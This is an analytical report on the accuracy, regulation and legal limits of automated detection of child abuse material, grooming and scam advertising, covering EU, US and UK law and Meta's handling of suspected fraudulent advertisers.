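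At 1 error in 50 billion, a matching tool would produce, on average, less than one false match across all of Microsoft's items. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 11.7 million of them, or more than 360 for each illegal item Microsoft found. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifier, since Microsoft's total leaves out whatever it missed, and a company would normally raise the threshold or have people check the flags. Still, the difference in error rates explains why a company can scan every upload for known images but needs to be selective about where it runs a classifier.

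Grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child in order to abuse them, is harder still to detect. The software rates a conversation on features such as the age difference and the pattern of the messages, and sends high-scoring conversations to a moderator. At Yubo, a French social app popular with teenagers, moderators took no action on 20% of the cases flagged as grooming or new images in 2023, and 13% in 2024. These results are far better than the Microsoft calculation would suggest, probably in part because approaches to children are more common on an app full of teenagers than in ordinary email. The figures don't measure how much grooming Yubo missed.

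Companies are reporting much more grooming. NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. Worldwide, reports of online enticement, a broader category, reached 1.4 million in 2025, after the REPORT Act, a 2024 American law, made them compulsory. So reports are growing fastest in areas where companies cannot simply match a file to known material.

### AI-generated images

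Hash matching works well because offenders repeatedly share the same files. Of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025, only 48% were unique. Image generators can produce a different picture every time, so companies have to rely more on classifiers. In November 2026 Ofcom responded to the limits of matching by introducing a duty to look for previously unseen material.

Investigators also have to establish whether the child in a picture is real. The Commission's review warns that this can divert effort from children who urgently need help. AI-generated images can also involve real victims, because offenders use AI tools to fake nudity in innocent photographs of real children or to alter images of past abuse.

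The number of AI-related reports is a poor guide to the scale of the problem. It rose from 67,000 in 2024 to more than 1.5 million in 2025, but NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes 1.1 million of these to Amazon AI Services. Amazon had been checking its AI training data, and its reports contained nothing police could act on. Of the rest, more than 145,000 concerned users who altered abuse files with AI tools, and over 30,000 concerned attempts to generate material from uploaded images and text prompts. Another 133,000 contained too little information to show how anyone had used AI.

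### Innocent people, and how companies count them

In August 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described how a false report harmed a father in San Francisco. He had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account, which held years of his emails and family photographs.

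Google's human reviewers check what its software flags, but they see a picture of a naked child and not the nurse's request. The case would also be missing from the error rates that companies publish. Google counts an error when its reviewer rejects the software's flag, and here the company stood by the flag. Meta's measure would not count the case either, because it counts successful appeals and this father's appeal failed.

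In 2025 many Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had wrongly banned them for child sexual exploitation. More than 100 people who believed Meta had banned them by mistake contacted the BBC that summer, and over 27,000 signed a petition about its automated bans and appeals. Meta restored several accounts after the BBC asked about them, which shows that its own appeals process had failed to correct some mistakes. Meta acknowledged a technical error affecting some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. The complaints cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because people chose to come forward and some may have broken the rules.

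Police figures look far worse than the companies' own. Germany received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, and its Federal Criminal Police Office classed 106,353 of them as relevant under German criminal law, leaving 48% that were not. American companies report under American law and their own rules, so a report can describe an image correctly even if the image is not illegal in Germany. Sweden also told the European Commission that some of the reports it receives do not reflect crimes under Swedish law. The 48% is therefore not the detectors' error rate, though opponents of scanning often treat it as one. The German total also includes reports about public posts and stored files, not just private messages.

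The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, obtained data on the 4,192 referrals that Irish police received from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2020. The police confirmed 852 (20%) as abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as false positives, such as pictures of children playing on a beach. The rest fell into neither group, so these figures, which are also old, don't show that 80% of referrals were mistakes. The police had kept information on people in the false-positive group, so even a quickly dismissed report could leave a record.

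### Tips that investigators cannot use

American investigators have complained that even correct reports can be useless. Early in 2026, officers from the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, a network of police units, told The Guardian that Meta's automated moderation was sending them "junk". Some tips described nothing criminal, and others suggested a crime but lacked the necessary images, video or text, according to Briefly's *Meta's AI sending junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say*. A New Mexico officer testified that Meta's tips to his department had doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators*. Officers suspected that Meta was flagging too much to avoid penalties under the REPORT Act, just as banks report defensively to avoid penalties.

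An officer has to read each tip, so a weak one delays work on the others. But none of this coverage gives the share of Meta's tips that were unusable, and officers naturally remember the ones that wasted their time. Meta told a Senate inquiry that it reports more than any of its peers because it has invested more in detection, and that it has built tools to improve its reports.

NCMEC found that more than 10% of the technology industry's reports in 2025 did not contain enough information to work out where the offence took place. At 12 companies, including Amazon AI Services, Grindr, Zoom and X.AI, over half of the reports had this problem. Meta was not on that list, which suggests that its tips usually had a location even when they lacked other evidence.

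In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC wrote more bluntly that many companies "regularly tout the number of reports they submit" without disclosing that millions lack basic information. This is a form of gaming, even if no one intends it, because a high number of reports makes a company look vigilant while the police have to sort through them.

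It is also easier to fix than a detector's blind spots. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to eight companies that had submitted more than 80% of the 2025 reports (The Star, *Meta, Amazon, X.AI pressed by key US senator on child exploitation*, 2026). NCMEC later told him that all eight had significantly improved their reporting, and some had apparently had the missing details all along.

### Encrypted messages and live video

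End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. The company carrying the message therefore cannot compare its images with a list or run a classifier on its text. The company can still act on users' complaints, public profile pictures and patterns of behaviour, but according to the Commission's review, companies do not consider such data effective for finding abuse images.

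The effect seems to be visible in the reports. EU-related reports from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024, while those from social media and gaming platforms rose slightly. NCMEC attributes part of a similar worldwide fall to services that adopted encryption and stopped scanning. In 2024 it also began letting companies combine reports about the same viral incident, which lowers the count. According to Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators*, internal documents disclosed at trial show Meta executives worrying as early as 2019 about how encryption would affect detection.

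Reports may fall only because companies can see less of the abuse, so police cannot tell from a fall in reports whether abuse itself has fallen. But encryption also protects everyone's messages, including those of children and abuse victims, from criminals and hostile governments. One proposed workaround is client-side scanning, in which software checks pictures on the user's phone before they are encrypted. Many security researchers think this defeats the purpose of encryption, because the company would be inspecting private material on people's own devices.

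Live video is also hard to scan because there is no finished file to compare with a list, so a classifier would have to judge the pictures as they arrive. If nobody records the call, nothing remains to check later. British police say more offenders are paying to have children abused on live video, sometimes for as little as £20, according to Vibe 107.6's *1000 suspected paedophiles being arrested every month*. Some offenders also move to services that do not scan. Report totals therefore reflect the services that scan, and five companies accounted for over three quarters of the reports in 2025.

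### Europe's temporary law lapses

European law protects the confidentiality of messages, and since December 2020 that protection has covered web-based email and messaging apps. Companies therefore needed an exemption to scan messages on these services. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption, later extended to 3 April 2026, that allowed scanning but did not require it.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a further extension of two years. Parliament wanted a shorter one, to August 2027, with a narrower scope, but could not agree terms with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. On 26 March Parliament rejected the proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). Europol, the EU's police agency, processed 1.1 million NCMEC tips for 24 European countries in 2025, and its director expressed grave concern, according to Agence Europe's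 *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. The head of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed, predicted in Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules* that proven tools "will be forced offline".

The largest companies kept scanning after the exemption expired. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat said in a letter that they would continue, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026). They evidently considered the legal risk smaller than the risk of being the company that stopped scanning. If they had stopped, Europe could have compared police results before and after, which might have shown how much scanning contributes to those results.

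A new exemption passed in July even though members of Parliament voted 314 to 276 in favour of rejecting the Council's text at second reading, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. Rejection at that stage requires a majority of all members, not just of those who vote. Parliament amended the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The law allows scanning until 3 April 2028.

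### What the Commission could not establish

The 2021 law required companies to publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology they used. The five companies that reported to the Commission all gave combined figures instead, and each chose its own method.

| Company | Reported error rate, 2024 | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that a human reviewer rejected |
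| Meta | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items acted on |
| Yubo | 13% | Flagged cases of grooming or new material on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | Restrictions reversed, out of appeals against restrictions |
| Microsoft | None | Microsoft said it had too little data |

Google's rate does not contradict the estimate of 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, because Google divides its errors by all matches rather than by all innocent images. Google's rate could easily have been twice or half as high by chance, since there were only ten errors in the year.

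Meta calculates its error rate from successful appeals, as TikTok did. Users contested about 76,900 of its 1.5 million actions in 2024, or 5%, and won 2.3% of those appeals. If the other 95% of actions contained mistakes at the same rate, the true error rate would be 2.3%, about 20 times what Meta reported. The people who appealed may not be typical, so this is only a rough estimate.

Governments' figures were no better. NCMEC counted 108,800 reports concerning Poland in 2023, but Poland told the European Commission it had received 117. Germany's total of 19,344 child victims in 2024 includes cases unrelated to the internet. The Commission concluded that the data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the law was proportionate, but added that nothing indicated it was disproportionate.

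Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, objects to that last step. In *Chat control evaluation report*, he argues that the EU should not make an exception to a fundamental right permanent when it cannot link the scanning to convictions. Missing data cannot show that scanning fails, either. But companies and governments had known since 2021 what they were supposed to count, and the Commission had already found in its first review, in 2023, that the figures were hard to compare. In November 2024 the Commission issued a standard form. The companies did not use it for their 2024 reports, saying it had arrived too late. The July law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), again calls for error rates for the different technologies, with the first reports due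 within six months.

### The permanent regulation

The Commission proposed permanent rules in May 2022. Critics call them "Chat Control" because the original version would have let authorities order companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. More than four years later, negotiators still disagree about private chats after a sixth round of political talks ended in late September, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*.

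The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament wants to replace it with compulsory scanning of particular suspects, approved by a judge. Parliament's version would spare almost everyone from being scanned, but police would need a suspect first, and many investigations start because a scan identified one. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains that in late November it was also unsettled whether voluntary scanning could cover new images and grooming. Detecting these is less reliable than detecting known images.

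Encryption had seemed closer to settled, since negotiators had provisionally excluded it, until a document leaked on 1 December. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland, which chairs the Council, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears this would open the way to client-side scanning. Another idea under discussion would combine continued voluntary scanning with wider detection orders. Civil-liberties groups reject it because each side would accept the other's form of scanning. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, reports that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Negotiators are due to meet on 8 December, and Reuter considers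 it far from certain that they will finish.

### Why American law does not order a search

The United States requires companies to report the abuse material they become aware of, but the federal reporting statute explicitly does not require them to monitor users or search for it. NCMEC stresses that companies use its list of fingerprints voluntarily.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, which normally needs a warrant to read someone's messages. The amendment does not restrict a private company that searches on its own initiative. But in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned drug tests on railway workers, the Supreme Court held that a private firm can count as an agent of the government if the government does enough to encourage its search. If Congress ordered companies to scan every message, a defendant could argue that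 the company had searched on the government's behalf without a warrant. A court that agreed might exclude the images from the trial, along with evidence police had found because of them, and some offenders could go free as a result.

Courts already disagree about what police may do after a voluntary scan. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email, and NCMEC opened the email and all four images. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a governmental body or agent and had carried out a search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four attachments, and the company reported them without any employee looking at them. An officer opened them without a warrant, which the appeals court for the western states ruled unconstitutional. Another appeals court had reached the opposite result in *United States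 v. Miller* (2020), reasoning that a hash match is so reliable that opening the file reveals almost nothing new.

In the western states, a company that reports automatically, without human review, saves staff time, but police may then need a warrant to look at the tip. The reasoning in *Miller* would also be hard to extend to classifiers. A hash match means that somebody has already looked at the same picture and judged it illegal, but police may be the first people to see a new image that a classifier flags, including one made by AI.

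## Britain's rules on detection technology and who tests its accuracy

Britain tells companies in some detail which detectors to use, while American law avoids ordering them to search for child abuse images because a court might then exclude the evidence they found. Under Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, Ofcom can recommend a kind of detection technology to a whole class of services or order a named company to use an accredited tool. Only the power to order includes an outside check on the tool's accuracy, and Ofcom has not yet been able to use that power. The recommendations already apply to known abuse images and should extend to new ones in early 2027. They largely let each company decide how accurate its detector needs to be.

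### Recommendations and orders

Ofcom puts its recommendations in codes of practice, which either House of Parliament can reject. A company that follows a code counts as having met the duties it covers. A company may use another method but then has to show that the method meets those duties, so most large companies will probably do what the code recommends.

Schedule 4 of the Act limits when Ofcom can recommend proactive technology in a code. Ofcom may do so only for duties on illegal content, children's safety and fraudulent advertising, and must be satisfied that the technology is proportionate to the risk on services of the relevant kind and size. It cannot use a code to recommend software that analyses private communications. Ofcom must also "have regard to" how accurate, effective and free of bias the technology is, but this duty doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy. Ofcom may set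 out principles to promote those qualities.

The second power is the Technology Notice, under section 121. Ofcom can use it to make a company find and remove terrorist content that users share publicly, or child abuse content shared publicly or privately. Ofcom must first obtain a report from an independent expert and consider whether something less intrusive would work. Any tool the notice requires must be accredited, meaning that Ofcom or a body it appoints has found that the tool meets the government's published minimum standards of accuracy.

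| | Code of practice | Technology Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | A class of services | One named company |
| Covers private messages | No | Yes for child abuse, no for terrorism |
| Who decides whether a tool is accurate enough | Mainly the company | An accrediting body, using government standards |
| In use in December 2026 | Yes | No |

The same classifier therefore needs no accreditation if a social network installs it because of a code, but a messaging company told to install it under a notice could refuse until somebody had accredited it.

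### The decisions of November 2026

Ofcom's first code for platforms, finalised in December 2024, made two recommendations on proactive technology. Companies should match uploads against fingerprints of known abuse images, and links against a list of web addresses where such images appear. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), an article by Graham Smith of the law firm Bird & Bird for a British technology-law society, describes both recommendations. Ofcom proposed a much longer list of recommendations in June 2025 and announced most of its final decisions on 16 November 2026.

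The minister for online safety, Ian Murray, put the results before Parliament the same day. They are changes to four existing codes and a new code on proactive technologies, according to *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026). Hash matching for known abuse images will extend to pornography sites where users upload material, and Ofcom now recommends it for terrorist material as well. The new code recommends that file-sharing services and the largest social networks use software that looks for abuse images nobody has identified before. If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom can issue the codes, and they come into force 21 days later. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, expects them to take effect in February 2027.

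A recommendation can change a company's behaviour quickly once Ofcom starts to enforce the duty behind it. In a programme aimed at file-sharing services, which offenders often use to distribute abuse images, Ofcom found serious concerns at 1Fichier.com and Gofile.io. Both then installed perceptual hash matching, a form of fingerprinting that also recognises slightly altered copies. This improved detection where it had clearly been lacking, and matching known images produces few errors. Ofcom could also easily see whether the two companies had complied. A classifier for new images will be harder to supervise, because a company can install one and set its threshold so high that it finds almost nothing.

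Martin reports that the November package will also require every platform hosting user-shared content to permanently ban adults it discovers sharing abuse images or grooming children. Victims are exempt, and people who promptly report an image they didn't want may be too, since otherwise someone could get an enemy banned by sending them one. These exceptions do not obviously help a parent whose medical photograph a classifier has misread, as happened to the father in San Francisco. A permanent ban greatly increases the harm a false positive does to the user but hardly affects the company, so it gives the company little reason to raise its threshold.

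Ofcom chose a milder measure for children's recommendation feeds. Platforms must keep suspected terrorist, hate, suicide and self-harm content out of these feeds while they assess it. The content stays on the site, so a wrong suspicion does less damage than a wrongful removal, and platforms can reasonably act on weaker evidence. But the measure is mild only if platforms assess the content promptly. If a post about recovering from self-harm waits three weeks for review, it loses most of the young readers it might have helped.

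### When a fingerprint cannot settle the question

In May 2026 Ofcom extended hash matching to intimate images shared without consent, including explicit deepfakes. In *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), Ofcom justifies this by the severe and lasting effects on victims, who struggle to get the images taken down and fear that they will resurface. Matching images against a database of fingerprints suits this problem well because the same picture tends to reappear on one site after another, and victims would otherwise have to find and report every copy. Ofcom recommends using a database such as StopNCII, which it calls the market leader.

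Unlike a child abuse image, an intimate picture of an adult may be lawful if the person in it agreed to share it, and the file itself doesn't show whether they did. A picture's fingerprint is therefore added to the database only if somebody has said that they did not consent. StopNCII lets people create the fingerprint on their own device, so they needn't send the picture to anyone. This protects victims from further exposure, but it also means that no analyst checks the picture before its fingerprint joins the list, whereas NCMEC's analysts do check abuse images.

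In principle, someone could register an embarrassing but lawful photograph, much as the MediaMuv fraudsters registered songs they did not own. A platform can prevent most such abuse by having a person look at a match before removing anything. This review takes little time when matches are rare, but it takes longer when a picture is plainly intimate and the reviewer has to work out whether the person in it consented to this particular upload.

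Context is also a problem with terrorist material, because a fingerprint cannot distinguish a supporter's copy of a video from a journalist's. The EU bans general monitoring duties, but Smith points out that the British Act envisages them. British companies will therefore have a regulator's endorsement for a method that European companies adopt on their own initiative. The accuracy of the results will depend on what happens after a match.

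### "An appropriate balance"

Ofcom's June 2025 draft shows how it approached the accuracy of classifiers. It did not set a maximum error rate. It drew up "proactive technology criteria", one of which was that a company should configure its tool to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". In deciding what was appropriate, the company should take account of

- the risk of the harm on its service, including how common the illegal content is there
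- the proportion of flagged items that are false positives
- how well its later checks catch those false positives
- for child abuse images and grooming, the importance of not sending false reports to the National Crime Agency or a foreign agency.

A second criterion was that people should review "an appropriate proportion" of what the tool flagged. The company should put more effort into review if its tool was less accurate, prioritize the items most likely to be mistakes, and again try to avoid false reports to the police.

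These are sensible things to think about, and a company that ignored them would build a worse detector. But two companies could consider all of them and reach very different results. Suppose that two similar services each receive 100 million public images a month, of which 1,000 are illegal, and use the same classifier. Company A sets a low threshold and has people review a tenth of what it flags. Company B sets a high threshold and reviews everything. (All the figures are invented.)

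| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal images flagged | 950 | 600 |
| Illegal images missed | 50 | 400 |
| Lawful images flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 37.5% |
| Lawful flagged images that no person reviews | about 90,000 | 0 |

There is a case for either choice. Company A finds 350 more illegal images, any of which could lead the police to a child. An inspector might tell Company A to review more flags by hand, because the draft links low precision to more human review, but could not cite a required figure that the company had missed. In this example, reviewing all the flags at 20 seconds each would take about 560 hours a month, or roughly four full-time staff. A large social network could easily afford that, so Ofcom could have required human review of every flagged image without making the measure unworkable, at least for a classifier with this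 error rate.

It is also unclear what should happen to flagged items that no person reviews. Under the draft, a flag gives the company "reason to suspect" that an item is illegal, and the company must then review it under its normal moderation process. The Act sets a higher standard, "reasonable grounds to infer", for treating content as illegal. As Smith reads the draft, the review could itself be automatic. A second piece of software would then make the legal judgement, and the only targets for its accuracy would be those the company sets and records itself.

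### Can users foresee what a company will remove?

Smith's main objection is that the draft fails a test in European human rights law, which binds Britain. A restriction on speech must be "prescribed by law", so people must be able to foresee with reasonable certainty how the rules will affect them. Smith argues that they could not, because providers decide how accurate the technology must be, how much human review to do and how many false positives to accept. A court would also struggle to judge whether the interference with speech was proportionate if nobody had said how much to expect. Both problems are more serious because measures that block speech before publication are usually treated with suspicion.

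Ofcom had anticipated some of this. It said the measure gave providers flexibility in balancing precision and recall, and conceded that this "could lead to significant variation in impact on users' freedom of expression between services". It still considered the measure proportionate overall, given the severity of the harms, the principles meant to keep the technology accurate and unbiased, and the safeguards elsewhere in the codes. The accompanying draft guidance also gave companies a way to avoid the requirement. If false positives stayed high and a company could not reduce them, it might conclude that the technology did not meet the criteria. Smith asks how high the rate would have to be, which the draft does not specify.

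Ofcom's reluctance to set a numerical standard can be defended on practical grounds. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common violations are. A minimum of 50%, for example, might be easy to meet on a file-sharing site popular with offenders and impossible on a service full of family photographs. The second service would have to switch its detector off or raise the threshold until it caught very little. A limit on the false-positive rate would be easier to apply across different services, but the same rate would produce ten times as many wrongful flags on a service ten times the size.

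A numerical limit would also do less for foreseeability than Smith's argument may suggest. If the law said that a detector could wrongly flag one lawful image in 100,000, a father photographing his child's rash would still not know whether his picture would be flagged. The limit would mainly help courts and regulators, who could compare the permitted harm with the benefit and check whether a company had exceeded the limit. Companies could serve much of that purpose, while keeping their flexibility, by publishing their error rates, measured on a random sample by a method that Ofcom prescribed.

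The November decisions removed part of the objection by narrowing what the detectors look for. The draft had covered fraud, grooming and the encouragement of suicide as well as abuse images. Smith notes that for many of these offences, guilt can depend on information from outside the platform, which the software doesn't have. For example, a classifier cannot determine from an offer to sell concert tickets whether the tickets exist. Martin reports that Ofcom told companies in November it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect images of child abuse. Context matters less for those images, though it still matters for medical and family photographs.

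Ofcom is also under pressure to move faster. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, written a week before the November announcement, Smith (2026) describes supporters of the Act who think the regulator is too slow and too cautious, and critics who complain of "baked-in over-removal". Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that it needs time because it must consult on its policies, base its decisions on robust evidence and take account of human rights law. Smith thinks such delay is a likely result of a law that leaves most of the detail to a regulator. Leaving accuracy to the companies shortens the process, since Ofcom doesn't have to establish and defend an acceptable error rate for each harm.

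### Who should test the tools

Technology Notices were supposed to settle the question of accuracy in advance, because someone has to decide whether a tool is good enough before Ofcom can order a company to use it. Ofcom consulted in December 2024 on how to make that decision, and there are broadly two ways to do it.

In an audit, the developer tests its own tool and submits the results with an account of its test data and methods. An assessor then judges whether the evidence is adequate. In independent performance testing, somebody other than the developer runs the tool on a dataset that the developer hasn't seen. Running every developer's tool on the same dataset also lets the assessor compare them. A tool that scores 95% on clear, well-lit photographs in its developer's own tests may be worse than one that scores 85% on blurred video stills in another developer's tests, even though its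 reported score is higher.

Ofcom gave the government its advice on 8 May 2026. It backed accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

The weakness of an audit is that a developer can mislead the assessor with real data and correct arithmetic. Suppose a tool finds 80% of illegal images, and its developer tests it on 20 different sets of 100 images. The results will vary by chance, and the best will typically be around 87% or 88%. If the developer submits only that test, the assessor can ask whether there were others but has to rely on the answer. A developer could get a similar result by leaving out images that it considered, perhaps sincerely, to be "unrepresentative".

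US Bank's validation reports had a similar weakness because the manager of the software wrote them. TD Bank's comparison of its old and new systems did not rely on anyone's account of how well the old one worked. Independent testing of detectors would have the same advantage.

There are still good reasons to hesitate before making such tests compulsory. A test of abuse-image detectors needs a large collection of abuse images, which very few organisations may lawfully hold. The organisers would have to add new material regularly, including AI-generated images, and keep the contents secret so that developers couldn't tune their tools to the test. Terrorist content would need examples in many languages, labelled by people who understood them. Even then, a tool's precision in the test would be higher than on a real service, where illegal items are much rarer. An audit can also check things that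 a single test cannot, such as whether the developer retests its tool after each update.

Obtaining images is less difficult than it may seem, at least for child abuse, because British police already maintain a national database of them and the organisations that compile fingerprint lists also have to look at them. One of these bodies could run a developer's software on its own premises and report the scores without giving the developer any images. Testing a random few of the tools submitted for accreditation would cost much less than testing them all, and developers would still have a strong reason to report their own tests accurately, knowing that somebody might repeat them. Ofcom rejected only *mandatory* independent testing, so a developer could presumably still submit an outside test as part of its evidence, though the developers most likely to volunteer are those who expect to do well.

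### Standards in force, and no accredited tools

The government published its minimum standards on 4 September 2026, and they came into force that month. A tool must meet them to be accredited, and Ofcom can issue a notice ordering a company to use a particular tool only if that tool is accredited. According to Ofcom, it or a third party must first set up a process for assessing tools against the standards. Once some tools are accredited, Ofcom can issue notices where it considers them necessary and proportionate. Martin reports that Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool by mid-November. Ofcom therefore could not yet order a company to use one, more than three years after the Act became law.

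The delay matters most for private messages, which the codes cannot cover. Large social networks will soon check publicly posted images with both hash matching and a classifier, but offenders can avoid the recommended classifiers by using private chats. For encrypted group chats, Ofcom's revised guidance allows a platform to judge a whole group without reading any messages, based on its profile picture, its description, or coded terms that a British police report supports. A group that advertises abuse images in its description is easy to judge. Coded terms carry more risk because offenders often use ordinary words as code, and some members may have joined without understanding them. Ofcom acknowledged that such enforcement "may interfere significantly with users' privacy".

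Campaigners had asked Ofcom to require client-side scanning on users' own devices. Ofcom answered that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices", but it left open whether a Technology Notice could lead to the same result. A notice can cover private messages, and an encrypted service could probably comply only by examining pictures before encryption or by weakening the encryption. Ofcom has said that its new rules will not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, though a company cannot escape them merely because they are expensive or require design changes.

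Such a notice would make the choice between audit and testing much more important. Private messages contain so many innocent pictures that even a tiny false-positive rate would produce many false alarms, and the public would have little evidence of that rate beyond the developer's own tests.

Fraud is an obvious candidate for Ofcom's spring 2027 consultation on further harms, but it has proved difficult before. In its first consultation, Ofcom suggested using keyword matching to detect some kinds of fraud, but did not go ahead. In June 2025 it proposed that large platforms look for suitable fraud detectors and use any that met its criteria, but it dropped that plan too in November 2026.

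## Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Ofcom has twice considered recommending fraud detectors and dropped the idea both times. Meta already had such detectors on Facebook and Instagram, and they flagged many of the advertisers behind scams. Meta often kept selling ad space to these advertisers but charged them more for it.

Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported this in late 2025 from internal Meta documents covering about four years. The Pulitzer Prizes later honoured their stories and reprinted them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He mostly disputed what the figures meant rather than whether staff had written them down.

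### How Meta priced suspicion

Advertisers compete for space on Facebook and Instagram in an automated auction. Before the bidding, Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if that probability was at least 95%. Advertisers who fell below that threshold but still seemed likely to be scammers had to pay more to win an auction. Staff called this surcharge a "penalty bid", and by the summer of 2024 it was central to Meta's efforts against scams.

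If the surcharge were 50% and suspected scammers responded by buying a third fewer ads (both figures are invented), users would see fewer of their ads, but Meta would earn as much from these advertisers as before, because 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. Meta could also sell the freed space to other advertisers. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall advertising revenue.

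A surcharge makes some sense when the evidence is uncertain, because a wrongly suspected business can keep trading. But it probably deters the worst scammers least, since those who take the most from each victim can best afford it. In 2024 Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices, and it charged the company more. Meta says it later cut ties with the company. Reuters found that the address of the company's registered headquarters did not exist.

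Santa Clara County in California has sued Meta over scam ads. In its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law*, the county argues that penalty bids also hurt honest advertisers, because the scammers who stay in the auction push up prices and take ad space from them. The county relies heavily on Reuters' reporting, so its lawsuit adds more argument than evidence.

Meta was also more lenient with advertisers who spent more. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" stayed open after more than 500 strikes. If Meta had considered only the harm to users, it would have been stricter with large accounts, because scammers with bigger budgets reach more victims.

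Large Chinese advertising agencies had a further protection, which Meta called "mistake prevention". When the software flagged an ad from one of their accounts, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Human review normally protects people from a detector's mistakes, but Meta's staff wrote that the delay here also gave scammers enough time "to accomplish their objectives".

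Horwitz tested this by renting accounts linked to such agencies and advertising a weekly return of 10%, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. The ads reached over 20,000 people in a week. In an earlier test without an agency, Meta's systems had shut down his flagged ads immediately. One reporter's test can't show how often this happens, but the result is consistent with the internal descriptions of the policy.

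### What a 95% threshold implies

Under the standard threshold formula, a firm would ban an advertiser only when it was at least 95% certain of fraud if wrongly banning an honest advertiser cost it 19 times as much as missing a scammer. This ratio is an inference from the rule, and Reuters does not report that anyone at Meta calculated it. If the software's probabilities are accurate, about 19 in 20 advertisers just below the threshold are scammers.

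To take account of the fraudster's own spending, which the standard formula leaves out, let m be the revenue the firm loses by banning any advertiser, g the extra cost of banning an honest one, and d the cost to the firm of leaving a fraudster alone. If p is the probability of fraud, banning costs m + (1 − p) × g on average, and doing nothing costs p × d. Banning is then cheaper when

p > (m + g) / (d + g)

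Quite different costs can lead to the same threshold, as these invented figures show.

| | m | g | d | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that worries about honest advertisers | $0 | $19 | $1 | 95% |
| Firm that protects its revenue | $95 | $0 | $100 | 95% |

The first firm waits for certainty because mistakes are expensive. The second would wait even if its detector's mistakes cost it nothing extra, because banning an actual scammer costs it almost as much money as the fraud does. The 95% figure alone doesn't show which firm Meta resembled. Caution can be reasonable, since a small shop that depends on Facebook ads can lose most of its customers through a wrongful ban. Meta gave a similar reason in 2025 when it began requiring more confidence before removing ordinary posts, but it isn't paid directly for those posts.

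Other documents suggest that revenue mattered a lot. In November 2024 staff estimated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. They wrote that this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

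### A limit on lost revenue

According to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit also covered revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake. Even if the team had made no mistakes and had blocked only the ads with the most legal risk, it could have cut the six-month revenue from those ads by only about 4%. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

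If the limit was binding, a better detector would have made little difference. It would have found more scammers, but the team could not have banned them without exceeding the limit. American banks similarly capped their alerts at the number their staff could investigate.

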